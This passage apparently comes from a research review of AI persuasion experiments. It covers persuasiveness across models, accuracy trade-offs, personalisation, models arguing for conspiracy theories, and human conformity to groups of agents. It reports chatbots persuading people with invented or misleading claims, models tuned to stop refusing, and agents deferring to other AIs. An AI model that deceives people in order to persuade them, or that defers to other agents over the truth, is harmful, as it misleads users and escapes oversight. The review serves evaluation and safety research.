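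With selection, the small Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and more persuasive than a model 50 times its size that didn't use selection. A small model can run on a laptop, outside the control of any company that might monitor its use, so anyone who screens only the largest models for persuasive ability could miss some of the most persuasive ones. Testing a model only once, at release, could miss them too, because an update can make a model several points more persuasive without changing its size.

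### Eight ways of arguing

In every experiment, the researchers also randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. The other seven named a strategy or offered a choice of strategies. The table compares each of these seven with the basic instruction, both across all the experiments and in the third alone, which used only commercial models. The last column gives the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the third experiment.

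| Instruction | All experiments (points) | Third experiment (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among the strategies | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Use devices from parliamentary debate | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Basic instruction | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Say that other people agree | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
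| Appeal to the listener's moral values | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Draw out the listener's views first | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |

Facts and evidence were the most persuasive overall, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. But in the first set of conversations, which covered only ten issues, the debating devices did slightly better.

The bottom of the table is more surprising because it includes moral appeals and listening first (known as deep canvassing), and researchers who doubt that facts change political opinions have put more hope in such strategies. The results don't show that these strategies fail when people use them. A story about personal experience may be less persuasive from a machine that has had none, and people may not feel that a chatbot is really listening. The researchers checked that the models had followed their instructions, but they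 used another model to do so.

### What one more claim is worth

The last column of the table shows information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. "Unemployment fell by two points last year" counts, but "we owe it to our children" does not. GPT-4o counted the claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' counts.

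Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion, by an average of 0.30 points per extra claim (interval 0.23 to 0.38). Information density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness across all versions of the chatbot in the study, and for 75% among commercial models. These percentages describe differences between versions, so they don't explain why the same chatbot moved one participant 30 points and another not at all.

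The researchers randomized the instruction, not the number of claims, so we can't conclude that the facts themselves persuaded people. A model that tries to give more facts may also write longer answers, sound more expert and be more specific, and any of these could change minds. The number of claims could also work as a cue, as the number of arguments may have done in Chaiken's experiment.

In the study's own data, the number of claims seems to explain only part of what makes a chatbot persuasive. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.30 points each, those claims would add about 0.35 points, but selection made the models 2.3 points more persuasive, so most of the gain must have come from something else about the replies. The instruction to say that other people agree is an even clearer exception. In the third experiment, it produced nearly eight more claims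 than the basic instruction, which should have added about 2.3 points, but it persuaded people slightly less. Claims about what others think may be weaker reasons than claims about what a policy does.

Hackenburg and colleagues can partly answer the objection that a model's writing style might inflate the count, because they also asked participants how much they felt they had learned and found the same pattern. This makes a counting error less likely, but a confident, well-organised reply can also make people feel they have learned a lot. A direct test would keep the length and tone of the replies the same and randomly vary how many sentences contain a checkable fact. If belief still rose with the number of facts, length and tone could not be the reason. An evaluator could also swap relevant facts for irrelevant ones to find out whether people weigh the facts or merely notice how many there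 are.

### More persuasive, less accurate

A second automated system searched the web and scored each of the 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. The claims' average score was 77, and 81% scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for calling a claim accurate.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to give facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The same instruction cut GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one but about 13 percentage points less accurate. Selection lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points, while imitation,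 which hardly affected persuasion, raised it by 5.

The researchers estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be with the most effective combination of model, instruction, training and personal details. Picking the best of hundreds of results would exaggerate the effect, because the top result is usually due partly to luck. They avoided this by predicting how persuasive each conversation would be from other parts of the data, then measuring the actual effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions.

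| | Average version | Most persuasive versions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on everyone (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Effect on initial opponents (points) | 15.2 | 26.1 |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives a rough estimate of about seven inaccurate claims in a conversation with one of the most persuasive versions, compared with about one in an average conversation. Nobody had told these models to lie. An evaluator who measures only persuasion would rank them best in the study, so evaluators need to score accuracy separately.

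The falsehoods might have helped to persuade people, or they might have been a by-product of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling the large Llama model to use made-up information. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to give facts, and if anything slightly less, by 0.7 points (interval −1.7 to 0.3). This favours the by-product explanation, but the test was weak. The instruction to invent things increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which was probably too small a change to have much effect on persuasion.

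The researchers also compared versions of the chatbot that made the same total number of claims. Those with more inaccurate claims were never reliably more persuasive, and in two of the four sets of conversations they were less so. But the smallest models made the most errors and were poor persuaders for other reasons, which would make errors look harmful to persuasion even if they had no effect. Experiments in which researchers tell a chatbot to promote conspiracy theories give stronger, though not conclusive, evidence about whether inaccuracy affects persuasion.

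### Conversation against a single message

The UK study found that talking with an AI changed people's opinions more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. With GPT-4o, the message moved people by 6.1 points and the conversation by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved them by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 more.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found no such advantage in an American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 people on how schools should handle controversial topics. GPT-4 argued against each person's view in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the person, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", which tries to get people to give their own reasons for changing their minds. Most of these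 moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither kind of conversation clearly beat the generic message, and the interview was often the weakest of the four.

The American experiments were smaller, but Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably have detected differences above about 1.5 points, so sample size alone can't explain why they didn't find an advantage of three points. However, all of their effects were smaller, perhaps because Americans already have firm views on immigration and schools. If a conversation multiplies a message's effect by about one and a half, as it did in the UK, it would add only about 1.5 points to a three-point message. That is at the limit of what they could detect, so the two studies may not conflict.

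The American and UK studies also differed in how much the AI had time to say. The American conversations lasted a few minutes at most, and when the researchers had a model summarise each text in a sentence, they found much the same arguments in the messages and the conversations. In the UK, people talked to the AI for nine minutes on average, and it could keep adding material, while the readers got 200 words. Conversation may therefore have had an advantage in the UK because it gave people more material, not because of the back-and-forth. Two other results fit this explanation. The motivational interview offered no new arguments and did badly, and the UK chatbots that drew out people's views before arguing were the least persuasive. To settle the question, an evaluator would need to compare a conversation with a written text of the same length and content.

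Whatever its cause, the conversation's advantage over the message may not last. The UK researchers asked some participants for their opinions again one month later. Among those who answered both times, the effect of a GPT-4o conversation had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 (interval 2.1 to 4.2) and the effect of the message from 6.1 to 3.0 (interval 1.5 to 4.5), so the conversation's lead had shrunk from 2.7 points to 0.2. In a second, larger set of GPT-4o conversations, the effect fell from 9.0 points to 3.8.

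Hackenburg and colleagues stress that 36–42% of the effect of conversation remained after a month, which is a real change in opinion from nine minutes of chat. But about half the effect of a short text written by the chatbot also remained. On this evidence, there is little reason to worry more about how a conversation with a chatbot will affect opinions a month later than about how a short text it wrote will. The intervals are wide enough that a difference of a point or two could remain.

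### Personal information about the listener

Many people fear that an AI will use personal data to find the argument that works on each individual, but the UK researchers found that personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. They tested three methods: giving the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, training models on conversations that included personal details, and letting the second model use those details when it chose among replies. The details included age, gender, education, ideology and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no single method added as much as one point. In the American experiments, the tailored message had no clear advantage over the generic one.

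In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing more with its side were about 81% higher than in debates between two people.

That headline compares a model that has personal information with a human who doesn't, so it mixes the effect of the information with the effect of being an AI. To measure the effect of personalisation, researchers have to compare the same model with and without the information, as the UK study did. They also need a large enough sample. If 900 people are split evenly between a personalised and a generic chatbot, and the remaining spread in their answers is 15 points, as in the earlier worked example,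 the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(1/450 + 1/450) = 1 point. An experiment that size could not detect a benefit of 0.43 points. It would produce a clear result only if the true effect was several times larger or if chance had exaggerated it.

Adapting to the listener could still help a lot even if supplying personal details has a small average effect, because what people type during a conversation may already give the chatbot much of the same information. If this fully explained the small effect, personal details should help much more with a single message, which the model writes before the person has typed anything. Argyle and colleagues found no sign of that. A simpler explanation is that most people respond to much the same arguments, so tailoring adds little. None of these experiments gave a model months of someone's private conversations, which could be more useful than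 their age and political party.

### Persuading without modelling the listener

A persuader who understands what the listener knows and wants should be able to choose better arguments. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states theory of mind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's 2025 model o3 to test whether a model needs this ability to persuade people.

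They designed a game in which the persuader tries to steer a listener towards one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, which in a scenario about AI policy are safety, the speed of development and public trust. That makes nine facts, and the persuader can see them all, but the listener lacks four. The persuader can win the listener over by revealing two of the missing facts, but loses by revealing everything, because the listener will then prefer a different proposal. In half the games the persuader could see what the listener knew and valued, and in the rest the persuader had to ask.

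A persuader who chooses facts at random rarely succeeds. Suppose the persuader makes six random picks from the nine facts, with repeats allowed. The chance of avoiding the two facts that would ruin the attempt is (7/9)⁶, or about 22%. If the persuader avoids them, the chance of picking both necessary facts is about 34%. The overall success rate is therefore 7.5%, the highest that random disclosure can achieve.

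In the first experiment, the listener was a simple program. It answered questions truthfully, gave no other information, and changed its choice only when a new fact made another proposal better by its assigned values. In the second, people played the listener with assigned values, and in the third they used their own values. The table shows the share of games the persuader won.

| Listener | Persuader | Listener's views hidden | Listener's views shown |
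|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | Human | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with assigned values | Human | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| Person with their own values | Human | 37% | 54% |

When the program's views were hidden, o3 did no better than chance at persuading it. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts. With people who had been assigned values, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game and still won half the time. Moore and colleagues found that the program, given the same facts as these people, would have chosen what o3 argued for in only 2% of the games with hidden views.

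The listeners with assigned values almost never chose worse than the program would have, and in about a fifth of games they chose better, so this result doesn't mean that o3 tricked people into bad choices. Part of the difference is that people cooperate. They say what they want without being asked, and they may go along with the persuader when two options seem equally good, whereas the program always stuck with its original choice. In the third experiment, the persuader could also change what people cared about, and in one game o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

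The comparisons between o3 and humans with hidden views are uncertain, because the researchers excluded 55% of the games in the second experiment and 65% in the third. In most of the excluded games, the listener's opening choice didn't match their values. The 94% comes from only 18 games, and its difference from the 43% is not statistically significant under looser exclusion rules. If the difference is real, it suggests that knowing what someone values can help a lot when the right facts differ from person to person, as they do by design in this game. In most political arguments the same facts seem to work on nearly everyone, which would explain why personalisation added so little in the UK.

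Failure against the program also does not prove that o3 cannot reason about minds. It may have had trouble planning over several turns, or dealing with a partner that never volunteers anything, which is rare in the human conversations that models learn from. The result matters for safety testing because a model that scores poorly on theory of mind may still be a dangerous persuader. Although o3 failed the strictest test in the study, it changed people's choices about half the time.

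## Checking whether false claims persuade as well as true ones

If chatbots persuade mainly through facts and arguments, true claims should be more persuasive than false ones. A chatbot can support a true claim with real evidence, but to argue for a false one it has to invent evidence or leave something out, and listeners may notice. If true claims do have this advantage, more persuasive chatbots would on balance make people's beliefs more accurate.

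To test whether true claims persuade better than false ones, researchers can recruit people who are unsure about a claim, randomly assign them to hear the same chatbot argue for or against it, and compare how far their beliefs move. A clearly larger shift toward the true side would support the hypothesis. Shifts of about the same size toward each side would count against it, provided the uncertainty interval around the difference is narrow. An experiment in which the chatbot argues only for the truth can't test the hypothesis, because it doesn't measure how well the chatbot persuades people of false claims.

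### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Much of the hope comes from DebunkBot, a chatbot that argued only for the truth. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to rebut that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic. The main analyses covered 2,044 believers. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, so a person who started at 80 out of 100 would typically end near 64. The reduction remained two months later, whereas in the UK study more than half of the change in political opinions had gone after one month. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

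In *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025), the same researchers then ran eight versions of the experiment on 1,297 people to find which part of the conversation reduced belief. The chatbot still reduced belief when people knew it was trying to change their minds, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when it had to persuade people without counterevidence.

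In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the original article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the public dataset contained stray rows from a code-merging error, and that the researchers had not screened participants quite as the article described. The researchers report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and size. The figure of 2,044 comes from the corrected data. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The average effect therefore looks sound, but it doesn't show whether the same chatbot could have talked people into a conspiracy theory just as easily.

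### Talking people into them

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Their January version reported three experiments with GPT-4o, and the July revision added a fourth with newer models, for a total of 3,996 American participants. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. The researchers then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, they told the model to argue like a confident expert and allowed it to invent evidence, whichever side it was on.

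The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained to refuse as little as possible, and the second used the standard version. Neither direction was detectably more persuasive in either experiment. The table shows results from the fourth experiment for the three models that mostly followed their instructions. An automated fact-checker judged which claims were false.

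| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |

Across these models, arguing for the theory moved belief by an average of 20.1 points, and arguing against it moved belief by 20.3. This is strong evidence against the hopeful hypothesis, at least for people who start out undecided.

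The measured effects of promoting and debunking the theory are about equal, but the true effects may differ, because no experiment included a group without a persuasive conversation. Suppose that answering the question a second time lowers belief by 3 points on its own. Measured effects of 20 points in each direction would then mean true effects of 23 points for promoting the theory and 17 for debunking it. If answering again raised belief instead, debunking would have the larger true effect. This problem doesn't affect the total difference between the two groups, because participants were randomly assigned. That difference was about 40 points, which is very large for one short chat.

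Participants also chose the theories themselves, so the model was not always arguing for something plainly false. The theories included a laboratory origin for COVID-19, which is much more plausible than a faked moon landing. Including such theories probably made it easier for the model to persuade people when it was promoting them.

Truth did have one advantage, in that debunking produced more very large shifts, such as those of 40 points or more. Averages can hide this. If ten people each move 20 points, the average is the same as if four move 50 points and six don't move, but in the second case four people have practically changed sides. Evaluators should therefore report how many people moved a long way as well as the average.

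It was hard to tell from participants' ratings of the chatbot that it was misleading them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues report that people who heard the case for the conspiracy found the AI more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterward, than people who heard the case against it. The paper is inconsistent on this point, because its pooled analysis of all four experiments shows higher ratings for debunking, by 0.23 standard deviations for the AI's performance and 0.09 for trust. The differences are modest in either direction, so a company that relies on user satisfaction to catch a deceptive chatbot would probably miss it.

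### Allowing only accurate claims

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. Its debunking worked as well as before, but its promotion of conspiracy theories became much weaker.

This happened partly because the model did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's effect without the instruction. In conversations where the model would argue either side, promoting was weaker than debunking by 3.1 points (interval 0.1 to 6.1), so truth had a small advantage once the model could no longer make things up.

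These figures also help show whether falsehoods persuade people or merely accompany persuasion, which the UK experiments left open. A drop to 64% suggests that the freedom to make things up accounted for about a third of the effect. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different participants and the researchers had not registered the third experiment separately. GPT-4o may also have been most willing to promote the theories with the best evidence, which would make accurate arguments look stronger than they usually are.

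Most of what the models told people in the first three experiments was accurate, even when they were promoting a conspiracy theory. In the quarter of those conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. A model can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out the context. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that NASA erased its original Apollo 11 data tapes without adding that recordings of the broadcast survive. Fact-checking each claim will not catch this, so the evaluator also has to ask whether the claims together support the conclusion and what a fair account would have added.

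An accuracy instruction protects users only if the chatbot's operator chooses to include it. Refusals that the developer has trained into the model are harder to remove, and the fourth experiment showed that they can work. GPT-5.2 was told to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed to lie, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Of the other three models, Claude Opus 4.6 promoted the theory in 97% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94% and Gemini 3 Pro in 88%.

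A model's refusals on one subject don't reliably predict what it will do on another. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to argue for things like radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them. Claude refused less consistently on conspiracy theories. People who can retrain a model can also remove much of its tendency to refuse, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o.

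### Correcting the false belief afterwards

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving the study. They first read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and was told to rebut each false claim. Afterwards they typically believed the theory less than they had at the start.

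In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against the theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed low. The corrective conversation therefore did not simply reverse the first one's effect.

The conditions for a correction were nearly ideal, though. It came within minutes, addressed the specific claims the person had just read, and came with an official notice that the first chatbot was unreliable. In ordinary life, nobody may know that a correction is needed. Older research is also less encouraging. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reviews decades of work on the continued influence effect, in which a false claim keeps shaping people's reasoning after they learn it is false. Researchers disagree about how well corrections work on average. Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis of 75 studies found no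 clear benefit for misinformation about science, but *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) challenges that result.

The researchers had to correct everyone straight away, so they could not measure how long the false belief would have lasted or compare it with DebunkBot's effect, which was still present after two months.

### What people would post

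In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. True claims had a clear advantage on this measure. After debunking, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude, Grok or Gemini promoted the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

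Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. This resembles normative influence. The posts were imaginary, so the numbers may not match real behaviour. If the pattern holds, a false belief that spreads through private chats would barely show up in public posts, and anyone who monitors only social media would underestimate how far it had spread.

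### Questions with a known answer

Conspiracy theories make it hard to compare true and false claims because the truth is less clear for some theories than for others. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with one correct answer. In the first experiment, 123 students discussed five questions with GPT-4.5, ending with one they were unsure about. On that last question, the model persuaded them 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% when it argued for the right one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

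In the fourth experiment, where participants were about 90% confident on average before the conversation, true claims persuaded more people than false ones. GPT-5 persuaded 78% of participants when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference just short of statistical significance. Human persuaders convinced 65% when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. One plausible explanation is that people who know something about a subject can spot a bad argument, but an AI is better than an ordinary person at making a wrong answer sound reasonable.

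The persuader always disagreed with the participant on these questions, so a persuader who was wrong always faced someone confidently right. Such people may be harder to persuade than people who are confidently wrong. The third experiment gives some reason to doubt that this explains the whole difference. When participants saw only the AI's answer, they accepted it no more often when it was true (25%) than when it was false (32%). In conversation, they accepted true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48%. This comparison is flawed because each participant's assistant was either always right or always wrong in those rounds, but it suggests that discussion can help people recognize the truth.

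Experience with a bad adviser did not protect people unless they learned the right answers. The third experiment also gave participants four conversations with an assistant that was always right or always wrong, then a fifth in which it argued against a correct answer they were confident in. Participants who were told the correct answer after each conversation gave in to the unreliable assistant 21% of the time and to the reliable one 67%. Without that feedback, they gave in to the unreliable one 48% of the time and to the reliable one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

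### Gullibility and firm convictions

Participants seem to have responded to what looked like evidence as a sensible person would, without any way to check it during the chat. By Bayes' rule, someone who moves from 50 to 70 on a conspiracy theory has treated the whole conversation like a single source that is right 70% of the time. That is too much trust to place in a chatbot that was allowed to lie, and the consent form had warned participants that the information might be inaccurate. But that level of trust wouldn't be foolish with an ordinary chatbot.

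The conspiracy experiments can't show whether a chatbot could do the same to people with firm convictions, because they excluded anyone with a belief score below 25 or above 75. The evidence on committed believers comes from attempts to talk them out of a theory. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that debunking worked even on beliefs deeply tied to religious and ethnic identity. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), it also worked on Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and the strongest deniers changed their beliefs the most. However, their beliefs also had the most room to weaken, and some of the change may be regression to the mean.

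Costello, Pelrine and colleagues leave two harder cases to future work: making firm sceptics doubt their position and entrenching people who already believe. Jones and colleagues come closest to testing the first. In their third experiment, participants abandoned confident, correct answers in 42% of the final conversations with an AI. But people's friendships and sense of self don't depend on their answer to a physics puzzle, so they can change it without losing anything.

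## Testing for herd behaviour when many machines agree

A single chatbot can talk people out of a correct answer. Several that agree might do it more easily, because people also notice how many others hold a view. Evaluators need to know whether people follow a majority to fit in or because they take its agreement as evidence, since the two motives call for different protections. Letting people answer in private should help those who want to fit in, but it won't help those who count one opinion repeated by five chatbots as five independent opinions.

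### Conformity to a human group

In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a reference line. The answer was easy to see, but the other six to eight people in the room were working for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 real participants repeated it on 36.8% of those trials. About three-quarters of them gave in at least once, as Lee and Lee (2026) note in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*. The pressure was strongest with a majority of three and weakened when even one other person disagreed with the majority.

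Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland with 202 participants, mostly students. Each sat with five people who were in on it and judged ten sets of lines. On the six trials where the others all gave a wrong answer, unpaid participants repeated it 33% of the time. Almost nobody made a mistake when the others were right. A second group, paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, had an error rate of 25%. An older review of 44 close copies of the experiment found a similar average rate of 25%, and *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 Bosnian replication in which 59% of participants gave in at least once.

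The Swiss participants also answered five yes-or-no political questions after hearing the others' answers. 72% said that trade unions should have more power when the group said so, compared with 29% when the group said they should not. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points, close to the result for lines. However, this gap compares two groups that may have pushed people in opposite directions, so each might have moved them only about half that far from what they would have said alone.

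Everyone answered aloud, so the experiment can't show how many people privately believed the wrong answer. Paying people for correct answers can help distinguish those who conform to fit in from those who think the others might be right. The money gives people a reason to stop conforming on easy tasks, but also a reason to copy others who might know better on hard ones. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment with 90 people in which a reward roughly halved conformity on easy tasks and increased it on difficult ones. The sample was small, but evaluators could use the same comparison with AI agents.

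### Information cascades

Herding can also happen among people who don't care about fitting in. Two papers from 1992, one by the economist Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, explain how. The second paper's model is simple enough to work through with Bayes' rule.

Suppose people decide in turn whether a supplement works, starting from even odds. Each has a private clue that is right two times in three, such as how they felt after trying a sample. They can see whether earlier people bought it, but not those people's clues.

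Ann's clue is favourable, so she buys. Ben can work out what her clue was. If his is favourable too, he also buys. If his is unfavourable, the two clues cancel out and the odds return to 1 to 1, and we assume he then follows his own clue. If both Ann and Ben buy, Cara knows that both had favourable clues, which puts the odds at 2 × 2 = 4 to 1. An unfavourable clue of her own would only halve them to 2 to 1, so she buys whatever her clue is. Dev knows this, so he learns nothing from her purchase and faces the same odds of 4 to 1. He buys too, and so does everyone after him.

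Two matching choices at the start therefore begin a cascade. The first two clues are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Otherwise they differ, and the next person starts again from even odds. Right cascades are four times as common as wrong ones, so one in five is wrong. If undecided people toss a coin instead, Ben's choice reveals less about his clue, and two cascades in seven are wrong.

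A long queue of buyers looks like much stronger evidence than the two clues it rests on. If 101 people instead pooled their private clues, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. But a cascade is easy to break. Someone whose own evidence is right nine times in ten would go against the crowd's odds of 4 to 1, and others who knew how good that evidence was would then reconsider. Evaluators can therefore also test for a cascade by showing people what evidence each member of the crowd had. People who then stop following the crowd were probably in a cascade, while those who keep following it may just want to fit in.

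### Five copies of one source

AI agents that read one another's answers before giving their own can start a cascade in the same way. But even agents that never communicate may provide little independent evidence.

Suppose five chatbots say that a claim is true, each is right two times in three, and the listener starts undecided. If the chatbots reached their answers independently, each one doubles the odds, to a total of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1, which justifies 97% confidence. If all five repeat one source, they double the odds only once. The result is 2 to 1, or 67%, the same as for a single chatbot.

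Users rarely know whether the sources are independent or copies, and even a small chance of copying greatly reduces how confident their agreement should make us. If there was a 10% chance from the start that the five were copies, their agreement justifies 83% confidence. If that chance was 50%, their agreement justifies only 70%. Unanimity is also evidence of copying, because copies always agree, while five independent sources of this quality would all agree only about 14% of the time.

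Five agents that run on the same model are nearly copies of each other. Developers can give them different names and personalities, and random variation in word choice makes their replies look different. But they learned from the same text and received the same post-training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Asking again may expose a random mistake, but not one the model has learned. Models from different companies are probably more independent, but they learn from much of the same public text.

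Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, measured how alike such agents are. People and agents described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, changing partners and seeing their partner's description after each round. Before any communication, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than the people's. When agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary. When they made up three-quarters, the group settled on terms like "triangle" and "asymmetrical", whereas groups with few agents preferred comparisons such as "rabbit". The experiment measured wording rather than truth, but it shows how agents that already agree can dominate a group.

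Agents also conform to each other. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested 12 language models and found that they gave in to a majority 13.3% of the time when its members had no stated identity, and 17.4% of the time when its members were presented as fellow AIs rather than humans. The increase is small, but it is a reason to collect each agent's answer before showing it the others'.

Evaluators can measure independence with two-choice questions that have known answers. If five agents are each right two times in three and err independently, all five will be wrong on about one question in 243. If they are copies of one another, all five will be wrong on one question in three. Some questions mislead almost everyone, so the evaluator should compare the agents with a group of people, or of unrelated models, on the same questions.

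### Adding more agents

To test whether the number of agents matters, researchers have to keep the arguments the same. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with agents they knew were AI. Either one agent gave all the arguments, or three or five agents took turns giving the same ones. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other.

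People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one such agent moved 0.16 points away from its view. The difference is 0.67 points, but with about 30 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.1.

More people also felt pressure to agree when there were several agents. When asked directly, one person in the one-agent group reported feeling pressure, compared with four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One participant said the agents were like a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". A host agent sometimes announced that the others all agreed, which may have added to this feeling.

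Song and colleagues conclude that five agents made more people reject the arguments, and suggest reactance as the reason. The evidence for this is weak, because they report no statistical test of rejection and did not measure reactance. The opinion changes that people reported point the other way. When the agents disagreed with them, 37% of the five-agent group said their opinion had changed at least somewhat, compared with 29% of the three-agent group and 18% of the one-agent group. The one clear difference between five agents and three was that people's existing opinions became more extreme when five agents agreed with them. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average, which makes the groups harder to compare. The experiment gives some evidence that three agents persuade people better than one, but it can't show what happens with more than three.

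### Unanimous panels and dissent

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied groups of AI advisers on questions with right answers. In the main experiment, 260 people each made 50 predictions from real records, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 or would commit another crime. They gave an answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a separate simple prediction program, accurate 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. People's first answers were right 64% of the time.

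Three advisers improved accuracy slightly more than one did on two of the three tasks. On income, for example, people were right 73.7% of the time with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further. How much the advisers agreed mattered much more than how many there were. The table shows how often people with three advisers changed their answer when they initially disagreed with the majority, depending on whether the majority was right.

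| Task | Majority right, all three agree | Majority right, one dissents | Majority wrong, all three agree | Majority wrong, one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Wanting a second date | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

Unanimous advisers persuaded people to give up correct answers about twice as often as divided ones did. They also persuaded people to give up more wrong answers, so a system that always adds a dissenter would protect users from some errors but leave others uncorrected.

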